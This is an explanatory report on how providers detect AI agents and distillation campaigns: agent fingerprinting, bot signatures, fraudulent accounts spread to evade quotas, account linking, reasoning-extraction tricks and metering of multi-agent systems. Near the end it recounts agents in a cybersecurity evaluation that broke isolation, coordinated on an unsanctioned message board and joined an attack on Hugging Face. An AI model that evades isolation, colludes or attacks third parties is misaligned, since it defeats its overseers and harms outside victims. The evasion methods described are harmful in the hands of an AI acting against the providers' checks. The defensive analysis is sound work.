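The clipped instruction is unusual because a failure is good evidence that a model wrote the answer. A person would not see the instruction, and a simple script would not understand it. A pass is very weak evidence that no model wrote the answer, since all four commercial agents passed every time.

Cloudflare's failure rate of zero excludes another agent, Skyvern, which the researchers had dropped after it couldn't get past Cloudflare in a pilot. Skyvern did pass Cloudflare's defences in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, so the result seems to depend on the set-up as much as on the agent.

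Timing varied too much across agents for one threshold to work. Median completion times ranged from 69 seconds for Browser Use to more than ten minutes for Devstral. Manus spent about a tenth of a second in each of the first four text boxes, which is too fast for typing, while GPT Agent spent 35 seconds in the first.

The agents differed from people much more in their written answers than in their timing or ratings. Rilla and colleagues represented the answers' meanings as numbers, as Liu and colleagues did with prompts, and measured the distance between the average agent answer and the average human one. The median distance was 21.1 for the fully open agents, 16.9 for the commercial models on Nanobrowser and 16.0 for the commercial products. These distances compare groups, and they don't measure how often a reader or a classifier could correctly tell whether an agent or a person wrote a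 single answer.

### Identities that agents declare

Software can also identify itself, but few agents do so in a way sites can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that seven of 30 agents published stable User-Agent names and network addresses. Six used User-Agent names like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is standardising such signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure:

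1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the published keys, and has an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.

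A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the request. The site can then recognise the same agent on later visits and set a rate limit for it, even if its network address changes. The signature doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon the address where its key is published and start again at another.

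If the signature covers only the minimum, anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature on any page of the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours and suggest that the signature also cover the page address.

Signing identifies only those who choose to sign. A missing signature does not show whether a visitor is a person or a program, because most web requests from both are unsigned. A site that treated every unsigned visitor as human would have let in 29 of the 30 agents in the index, while treating them all as bots would shut out people using ordinary browsers. A signature also does not guarantee admission. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent sent signature headers but still got stuck at Turnstile.

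The proposal was still a draft in late 2026. The working group had adopted it on 1 September, and *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites an October revision. At a meeting in November 2025, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked the group to define the problem and its uses first, and Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address (IETF, 2025). The later draft requires sites to look up a key together with its address, never by the key alone.

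Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose an alternative that would let sites authorise bots and limit their rates without linking a request to a particular sender. This would suit a site that only needs to control volume, but it would be less useful to an investigator trying to identify the sender.

Other proposals would attach more information to an agent's identity. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), also a draft, describes a file in which an agent states its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. A site could compare that figure with the agent's actual usage. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another IETF draft that would give each agent an identifier inside a certificate or signed token. No working group had yet adopted that draft. The paper also covers Google's A2A protocol, in which agents identify themselves to one another with cards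 that their publishers may sign.

None of these methods proves that a model wrote a request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity.

Linking an agent to a person requires a further step. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents send a delegation token, a credential that connects the agent to its user's existing account without revealing who the user is. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Web Bot Auth has no format for such tokens. Meunier and Major leave delegation and authenticating human users out of their protocol, and they advise against tying keys to individuals because sites could use the keys to track people.

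### What carries over to a provider's API

The fingerprinting study and the survey study concern websites, so their results apply most directly to a provider's own chat site, where the provider can run JavaScript, observe typing and set a puzzle. These methods may catch some of the software that turns free chat products into makeshift APIs.

Every caller at the API itself is software. The provider still sees the network address, the Client Hello and the headers, but an API client normally doesn't run JavaScript, so the provider can't use the most accurate layer of identification. The 80.6 per cent accuracy for address and TLS together doesn't apply here either, because the classifier left out download tools, which most resemble API clients. cURL shared one TLS fingerprint with wget, another download tool, and a second with OpenClaw when that agent fetched pages through a Python library. An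 agent and a bookkeeper's script built on the same library would probably look alike.

A fingerprint can still reveal a change in how a key is used. If requests made with a key have always come from one network and one library, then suddenly come from a different network and library, the owner may have moved the software or someone may have stolen the key. Fingerprinting is weaker when requests pass through a gateway or reseller, because the provider then sees the fingerprint of the intermediary's software.

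A CAPTCHA on each API request would block the legitimate programs the API is meant to serve. A provider could require one when a customer opens an account, but would learn nothing from it about what sends later requests.

The survey's text checks would also be hard for an API provider to use. The clipped instruction worked because the agents were reading a page that the researchers had written. A provider could hide instructions only in its answers, which would make those answers worse for paying customers. It also lacks thousands of human replies to the same question to compare with a prompt, and the prompt may combine a template, a long document and a few words from a person.

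Signatures would fit an API better. Software sends the API key itself with every request, and nothing distinguishes a copy from the original. A private signing key stays with the customer, so someone who intercepts a request can't sign new ones, though a thief who breaks into the customer's server could still copy the key. In April, Sheffer (2026) circulated a separate IETF draft that uses signatures to authenticate software services to one another, and it is closer to this case than Web Bot Auth.

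A provider that adopted Web Bot Auth would need to require agents to include a digest, or hash, of the request body in what they sign. The body contains the prompt, and the minimum signature does not cover it. Without the digest, a gateway could change the prompt and the signature would remain valid.

Suppose the tutoring company gives its homework agent a separate signing key. The provider could then count the agent's requests separately from the pupils' questions, even though both use the same account. The provider would have to trust the company to use that key only for the agent, because another script with the same key would produce equally valid signatures. It would also still have to ask the company, whose identity it may have checked when the account opened, which person was responsible for a request.

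## Traffic spread over thousands of accounts

An operator who controls enough accounts can keep each one below any per-account limit. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed campaigns that used thousands of accounts at a time to collect material for distillation. To detect such a campaign, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together, and its usage records contain only some of the evidence for that.

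### The price of another account

Suppose an operator wants *V* answers a day, and the provider investigates any account that takes more than *t*. If the operator divides the work evenly among *V*/*t* accounts, each takes *t* and none crosses the threshold. For a million answers a day, the operator needs 1,000 accounts if the threshold is 1,000, or 10,000 if it is 100. Quotas have the same weakness, since every account has its own token bucket.

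A quota on each account therefore doesn't limit how much the operator can collect, but it does raise the cost of each answer. If an account costs *c* to open, gives *t* answers a day and is closed by the provider after *L* days, it adds *c*/(*tL*) to the cost of each answer. An account that costs $5 and lasts 30 days at 1,000 answers a day adds less than 0.02 cents per answer. A 1,000-token answer from Claude Opus 5 costs 2.5 cents in output alone, about 150 times as much. The account would cost more than the answers only if it yielded fewer than 200 of them.

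The provider can make it more expensive to spread traffic over many accounts by lowering the threshold, closing accounts sooner or making them harder to open. A lower threshold is hardest on honest customers with a lot of traffic, such as the tutoring company, which sends about 6,700 questions a day through one account.

Subscriptions can make each answer far cheaper. In July 2025, Anthropic complained that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (Al-Sibai, *Anthropic Users Melt Down After Company Institutes New Rate Limits*). If that meant $20,000, the subscriber paid one cent for each dollar's worth of usage. Anthropic introduced weekly limits on each subscription that August, but an operator who wants more usage can buy another subscription.

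A flat fee gives the operator a reason to run every subscription at its limit, which a provider can easily see. An operator who uses only a tenth of each subscription's allowance is less conspicuous but pays ten times as much per answer as one who uses all of it.

### How much each account sent

In February 2026, Anthropic gave separate totals for the three laboratories it accused of distilling Claude. An exchange is a prompt and its answer.

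| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive material |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Together they made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. At 50 requests a minute, the limit on Anthropic's lowest tier at the start of May, an account could send that many in under 14 minutes. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the old limit of 8,000 output tokens a minute would raise that to about 83 minutes.

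Anthropic has not published how the exchanges were distributed among the accounts, and the number per account probably varied widely. It counted only "hundreds" of accounts for Moonshot. If that means between 200 and 1,000, each made an average of 3,400 to 17,000 exchanges, many times the overall mean.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, starts new accounts with low limits, and closes accounts that it catches, so operators who expected to lose accounts would need spares. Spending caps don't explain why they used so many. At the current price of Opus 5, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens would cost $400,000 in output, which two accounts on today's Scale tier could spend in a month.

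In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, had made 28.8 million exchanges through over 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026). By September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so some exchanges may be in both totals.

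Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing its own customers' requests to Claude. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

OpenAI disclosed on 30 September a campaign to copy its models' capabilities. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users.

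| Campaign | Requests or exchanges | Accounts or users | Mean for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| OpenAI's campaign, two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

Even on Alibaba's peak day, the average account sent only about one request every 100 seconds, roughly 1 per cent of what a limit of 50 requests a minute allows. A reading-speed test could still have caught those accounts if they were presented as belonging to individuals, because one person would need about 45 hours to read that day's 860 or so answers at 1,000 tokens each.

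The same test would be useless against Moonshot's relay. Each account averaged between five and six requests a day, about as many as an occasional chatbot user sends, and people had written the requests. They were model-to-model traffic only because of how the answers were used. Anthropic alleges that both Moonshot and DeepSeek used answers to live customer conversations as training data.

OpenAI's users averaged two suspicious requests a day. The published figures don't include any other requests they may have sent, but the suspicious ones alone could not have triggered a volume alarm on any account.

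A campaign can also be small enough to need very few accounts. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes one, reported by Google in February, that used over 100,000 prompts to try to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. A single account limited to 50 requests a minute could send 100,000 prompts in about a day and a half.

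These campaigns aren't a representative sample. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes its cases as the most notable and novel Anthropic has identified, rather than typical misuse. Campaigns that no provider noticed are missing, and they may have used each account even less.

### Resellers

Many of the accounts belong to resellers. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Anthropic has not said how many of the network's accounts were among the 24,000 in the February total.

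The scale had grown by October. Anthropic said the networks controlled hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, using false identities and stolen payment methods, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. They also resold Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A reseller can therefore have thousands of real customers who only want a chatbot, and their ordinary questions help hide a laboratory's prompts, even from a detector that reads the text, such as the one by Liu and colleagues.

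In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It describes a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that get round regional restrictions and make requests harder to trace. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Some reach the models through cloud platforms or through third-party services that automatically obscure information about the user.

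Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that, according to the advisory, operators use central systems to send each request to a route with capacity and quota left, and to switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. If a provider allows 10,000 requests a day through its own API and two clouds allow 10,000 each, the operator can send 30,000 a day, while each of the three companies sees at most a third of the traffic in its own records.

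OpenAI had also told a US congressional committee, in a letter on 12 February, that Chinese companies used networks of unauthorised resellers to evade its controls.

### How providers link accounts

A provider can link accounts by their shared traits. If two accounts use the same payment card, the provider groups them. If a third account shares a network address with either of them, it joins the group, and the search continues until no more accounts qualify. The provider can then add up the group's usage and test the total as if it came from one account.

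Pooling also makes some tests possible. Liu and colleagues' detector needs a batch of 1,500 prompts, more than twice what the average account in the February disclosure sent, but three such accounts together would fill a batch.

Anthropic and OpenAI have described several kinds of linking evidence, and only some of it is metering data.

| Evidence | Where a company reported it | Is it metering data? |
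|---|---|---|
| Synchronised timing | DeepSeek's accounts | Yes, the usage record has the time |
| Identical usage patterns | DeepSeek's accounts | Partly, depending on which patterns |
| Shared payment methods | DeepSeek's accounts | No, they are in the customer's billing details |
| Network addresses | Anthropic's February campaigns | No, they are in connection logs |
| Repeated or related prompts | Anthropic's February campaigns, OpenAI's July campaign | No, they are in the text of requests |

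Anthropic interpreted DeepSeek's synchronised traffic as load balancing, in which software distributes work so that no account has too much. Usage records are well suited to detecting this. Suppose two accounts are each active in ten separate minutes of a day. If they chose those minutes independently and at random, they would share 0.07 minutes on average, so eight shared minutes would be very hard to explain by chance.

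However, comparing every pair of accounts can produce many false links. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so a coincidence with odds of one in a million would still link 500,000 pairs. Honest accounts often follow the same schedules, since classes start at nine and many companies run automated jobs on the hour. They may also share payment cards or network addresses, for example within a family or a university. One false link can join two large groups, so a provider has good reason to require at least two unrelated kinds of evidence before linking accounts.

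Usage records can also show accounts changing behaviour together. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The model and time fields are enough to detect the move, although many honest customers also switch on release day. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was still running and compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans to support its conclusion that MiniMax was responsible.

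OpenAI worked mainly from the text. After finding the first 4,000 users, it searched for related patterns in prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators wanted the model's protected reasoning because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning before sending it to the customer's software, which returns it with later requests. In one method, operators copied the encrypted reasoning into another conversation and asked a model there to write it out in plain text. The wording of such a request can reveal its purpose, but its token count may be the same as an ordinary request's.

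The advisory's five warning signs combine metering with other evidence. Three apply to single accounts and need only usage and subscription records: activity around the clock, a high ratio of usage to subscription price, and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. These work best against an operator trying to get full value from each subscription. The other two are coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts and sudden changes in identifying metadata. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks, which would raise the price of an account, and information sharing between companies.

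Linking accounts doesn't establish who is behind them. Tracing 20,000 accounts with shared payment details may lead only to a reseller, whose customers may include one laboratory and thousands of individuals. Banning all the accounts would cut off every one of those customers, and identifying the laboratory takes further evidence. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's traffic to particular researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's traffic matched public profiles of senior staff. It did not specify which metadata it used.

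### What reduced extraction from Claude

On 12 October, Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before. The company also claims that its safety system has a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Both figures appear in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times.

Anthropic introduced several measures, which The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides into three groups:

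1. Anthropic restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts. It also stopped new accounts from editing Claude's earlier part of a conversation.
2. It added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning.
3. It banned accounts, imposed tighter usage caps on persistent offenders and began charging for some blocked requests.

Only the third group involves metering and quotas, and Anthropic has not published a separate estimate of its effect. According to CNN Chile, the company dates the fall to when it introduced the classifier. This suggests reading the content of requests caused most of the fall, although Anthropic introduced several measures gradually and they could have contributed.

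The result also measures only extracted reasoning, so it doesn't show a 99 per cent fall in all distillation. It doesn't cover a laboratory that trains on ordinary final answers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the total could also leave out new tricks that its classifier misses. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the claims rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will last. The company said it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round them.

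Some of the extraction may have moved to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory also known as Z.ai, tried to distil Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards degraded its attacks, and then switched to an older Claude model and another company's model.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test that separates safeguards from quotas more clearly. It measures the share of attacks that succeed, which doesn't depend on how many accounts an operator has. Automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that success at extracting reasoning from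 the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. All these figures are one company's internal results.

Even so, caps and charges can make a classifier more effective. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an operator needs 1/*p* attempts on average for one success, or about two attempts at 54 per cent and 500 at 0.2 per cent. If a provider charged 2 cents for every attempt, including blocked ones, each success would cost about 4 cents at the higher rate and $10 at the lower. With a cap of 100 attempts per account, an operator at the lower rate would need five accounts for each success. The calculation assumes that attempts succeed independently, which overstates the number of attempts needed, because an operator who finds a method that works can use it again.

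Operators make many attempts. Anthropic described one laboratory's test of 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where its false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for operators who pay their own bills, but if they use stolen cards, someone else pays.

The classifier's mistakes also affect honest customers. If it wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of the tutoring company's 200,000 questions a month, the company would pay only about $4.20 for the 200 unanswered questions, but 200 pupils would have to ask again. Some developers also had to change their software to suit the new restrictions on reasoning.

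Quotas can also limit the damage while a provider is still looking for a campaign. Anthropic says it banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. At the old limit of 8,000 output tokens a minute, an account could get about 960 answers of 1,000 tokens in two hours, so 16 million answers would need almost 17,000 accounts. An account on today's Start tier could get 20,000 such answers from Opus 5 in that time, so 800 accounts would be enough. The higher limits help honest customers, but they have also made each fraudulent account on that tier more valuable.

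Bans have to continue as long as operators can open new accounts. OKdiario reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that private defences amount to triage, because operators replace accounts within hours and face almost no other consequences. It recommends escalating government sanctions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's autumn results, reported after the article appeared, suggest that technical defences can do more against the extraction of reasoning than the article claims.

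The US agencies also recommend altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which quotas can't do. A provider could reduce the depth of the reasoning, vary the style or send the requests to a weaker model, all without telling the customer. This would spoil the training data while giving the operator less reason to change accounts. It would also be harder on a wrongly suspected customer than a rate limit, because the customer can see and question a rate-limit error but may never find out that the answers were made worse.

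### Disputes over attribution and effect

Chinese officials and companies have rejected some of the accusations. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the US claims lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October claims.

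The complaint is about unauthorised copying through fraudulent accounts, not distillation in general, so the ministry's point about technique doesn't address it. The factual objection is harder to settle because the companies have kept most of their evidence private.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in its February attributions and listed the kinds of evidence behind them, but that announcement did not include the network addresses or records themselves. OpenAI gave less detail, attributing a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot and saying it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's post contained no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also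 didn't say how many of the 15,000 users had links to Moonshot or how many of their attempts succeeded.

The agencies' advisory lists American models that it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the passage can't be right as written, which is a reason to be careful with the advisory's other details.

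Even if every attribution is correct, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a laboratory gained. The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and says DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Just Security, though it favours sanctions, is more cautious. It says outsiders can't easily measure the gain from a campaign, and that the gain probably depends on the ability being copied, the new model's design and the laboratory's skill in using the data. It also cites a US official's claim that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled American chips, which would be a separate source of progress.

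OpenAI's own experiment gave mixed results on whether exact reasoning trains a student model better than summaries do. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. The first copy received the exact reasoning, and the second received the summaries shown to ordinary users. The first copy usually performed better after the first round of training. After further training, it led only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the second copy did better with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber abilities. The experiment also suggests that a laboratory can learn much from the visible answers, which remain available to any account in good standing despite the restrictions on reasoning.

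Critics also question the accusers' right to complain. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and received no reply before it published. The comparison is relevant to what the law should prohibit, but not to whether 24,000 accounts were fraudulent or who controlled them.

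## What usage totals show of agents calling agents

Knowing which accounts belong to one operator doesn't reveal how the requests inside them depend on each other. A provider counts the tokens that go into and come out of the model, but doesn't record where the input came from or where the output went. If one agent's answer becomes part of another agent's prompt, the provider counts the same text first as output and later as input, with nothing in the usage record to connect the two.

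### Totals without links

In a diagram of agents calling agents, each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output became the second's input. Metering records each agent's total input and total output, but not which agents the arrows connect.

Suppose agents A and B each write 1,000 tokens, and agents C and D each receive 1,000. A may have written to C and B to D, or A to D and B to C, or A and B may each have sent half their text to C and half to D. The four totals are the same in every case, so they don't show which agent wrote to which. For *n* agents there are 2*n* totals, one for tokens written and one for tokens received by each agent, and *n*(*n* − 1) possible sender-receiver pairs. Six agents therefore have 12 totals and 30 possible pairs.

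The group's input and output totals don't have to match either. An agent's output may go to a person, and its input may come from a website. If an agent sends a 1,000-token report to five others, it adds 1,000 tokens to the group's output and 5,000 to the group's input.

### One prompt and 102 calls

Suppose a developer asks a coordinating agent to look for bugs in a large program. The coordinator calls the model once to divide the job into five tasks, starts five workers, and calls the model again to combine their reports. Each worker makes 20 calls with the same token counts as the 20-step coding agent described earlier.

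| Agent | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 2 | 11,500 | 2,500 |
| Each of the five workers | 20 | 325,000 | 24,000 |
| All six agents | 102 | 1,636,500 | 122,500 |

At the prices assumed earlier, the job costs about $11.25 without caching. The coordinator writes five 300-token task descriptions, and the workers return five 1,200-token reports. The agents therefore exchange only 7,500 tokens, less than half a per cent of the tokens billed.

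If all six agents share a key, the bill shows only the totals in the bottom row. One agent that made 102 calls could produce the same totals, and so could several programmers working separately. The individual usage records would be more informative. Five overlapping runs that begin just after a short request suggest a coordinator. An investigator might also notice that the coordinator's second request is 7,500 tokens longer than its first, which is the combined length of its own first output and the five workers' last outputs. This matching might work on an account with little traffic, but on an account that runs hundreds of such teams at once, many unrelated requests would match by chance.

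If each agent has its own key, the customer gets six rows and can see which worker is expensive. The rows would look the same if a scheduled job had started the workers, or if each worker had passed its findings to the next. Separate keys are also awkward when agents start other agents during a run. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes early versions that started 50 subagents for simple queries, and each subagent would have needed its own key.

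Trace identifiers supply most of the information missing from usage totals about which operation started which. A trace is a log of the operations that one prompt sets off. Each operation, called a span, has its own identifier, the trace's identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. The example would produce 108 spans, one for each of the six agents and 102 calls. The developer can follow the parent identifiers from any worker's call to the worker, then to the coordinator, and then to the original prompt.

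| Record | What it shows in the example | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for a shared key | 1.76 million tokens | The provider and the customer |
| Totals for a key per agent | What each of the six agents consumed | The provider and the customer |
| Individual usage records | The time and size of each of the 102 calls | The provider |
| Trace | Which agent started each call | The developer, or a monitoring company it uses |

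Even a trace doesn't show who wrote the text in a request. If one worker reads a file that another wrote, the trace still records the coordinator as the parent of both, and no parent identifier links the two workers.

The developer holds the trace because the developer's software writes it. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets standards for such logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a model call from the caller's side. That document and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still have the status "Development", so field names may change. According to Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, traces from Claude Code identify the conversation and each tool call but leave out agent names and token usage. A customer may therefore have to match traces that show how calls are linked with token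 counts from a separate system.

A company that runs the agents itself can record which agent calls which without reading what they write. Anthropic, for example, added full tracing to its Research feature, in which a lead agent sends subagents to search the web. It monitors the agents' decisions and the structure of their interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations. A provider can't do the same for agents that customers run on their own machines.

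### How many tokens agents use

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that, in its data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. It did not say how much token use varied between sessions. The figures come from one company's products and are well over a year old, so they are only a rough guide to current systems.

The extra tokens seem to have improved results. On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent using Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Developers have a good reason to run agents that use many tokens, so high usage is not a sign of misuse.

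A provider can't use these averages to recognise a multi-agent system from its total token use. If an average chat uses 10,000 tokens, then 150,000 tokens could be one multi-agent job, nearly four single-agent jobs or 15 average chats. They could also be one long chat. In the earlier example, a 40-turn chat used nearly four times as much input as a 20-turn chat, which is about the same as the reported ratio between an agent and a chat.

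### Budgets, step limits and hard stops

Usage totals can help stop an agent from consuming tokens, although they can't show why it is consuming them. An agent may repeat a failing action indefinitely, or start other agents that start still more. For example, early versions of Research kept searching for sources that didn't exist.

Anthropic dealt with this partly by writing effort rules into the prompts. A simple question should take one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than ten subagents. The model may misjudge the question or ignore the rules. A counter in the surrounding software is more dependable because it can block the next call whatever the model decides.

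The simplest counter limits each agent's steps. This bounds the cost only loosely, because an agent resends its history with every call. At the assumed prices, the 20-step agent costs $2.23, while a 100-step agent would cost about $41, or 18 times as much for five times the steps. A step limit also doesn't restrict the number of agents. If each agent starts five others for three generations after the first, there will be 156 agents, which can make 3,120 calls without any of them exceeding a limit of 20.

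A shared budget closes that gap. The software subtracts the cost of every call from one balance and rejects any call the balance can't cover. It has to reserve the money before sending the request. Otherwise, if five workers check the balance at the same moment and 20 cents remain, all five can make an 18-cent call, spending 90 cents in total.

The provider's spending cap applies to everything on the account, including agents whose own counters have failed, whereas an alert lets the spending continue until someone acts. Suppose a loop on an Anthropic Start account produces output from Claude Opus 5 at the full rate of 400,000 tokens a minute, which costs $10 a minute. Usage figures usually appear within five minutes, so the loop may spend another $50 before a monitoring program can detect that it has passed a threshold. If the alert arrives at midnight and nobody reads it until eight, the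 loop could spend $4,800, but the account's $500 cap would stop it within 50 minutes. On the Scale tier, the same eight hours would cost $24,000 at the higher rate, which is well below that tier's cap, so the customer would need to set a lower one.

A hard stop also interrupts legitimate work. If the tutoring company ran a faulty agent in the same workspace that handles its pupils' questions, a cap on that workspace would cut off all 10,000 pupils. Giving the agent its own workspace and cap would limit the interruption to the agent.

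In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose measures that could catch a runaway agent before it reaches a cap. They are concerned with attackers who deliberately make an application waste resources. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for ten tasks, ten subtasks for each, and a web search for every subtask, all repeated until the agent finds an impossible task.

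| Proposed measure | Warning sign | Can usage records supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out ratio | Many tool calls from one user prompt | No, the developer needs a trace |
| Step counter | Too many turns in one task | Only if each task has its own key |
| Token burn-down | Rapid consumption, with 100,000 tokens as an example | Yes for a key, but not for a task |
| Cache hit rate | A sharp fall, such as from 40 to 2 per cent | Yes |
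| Cost against baseline | High cost for a user without more completed tasks | The cost, but not the completed tasks |
| Similarity check | The agent keeps trying to make the same tool call | No, the developer needs the content |

The fan-out ratio is the most informative of these for agents that call agents, but it also depends most on links. The coordinating agent in the example turned one prompt into 102 model calls, which looks the same on a bill as 102 prompts with one call each.

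In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates or false positive rates for these measures, and their thresholds are illustrations. If a developer applied the figure of 100,000 tokens to a session's running total, each worker in the example would cross it on its 11th call, and so would the person discussing an essay in the earlier 20-turn chat, on the 11th turn.

### The message board at OpenAI

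An incident in July 2026 can be used to test what token counts could reveal about agents that communicate without permission. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

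With 1,200 agents, there are 2,400 totals (input and output for each agent) but more than 1.4 million possible links from one agent to another, so the totals generally can't show which agents are calling which. A message board makes this harder, because an agent can write a message once and hundreds of others can read it. The message counts once as the writer's output and again as input for each reader, where it is mixed with web pages, program code and everything else the reader's tools return.

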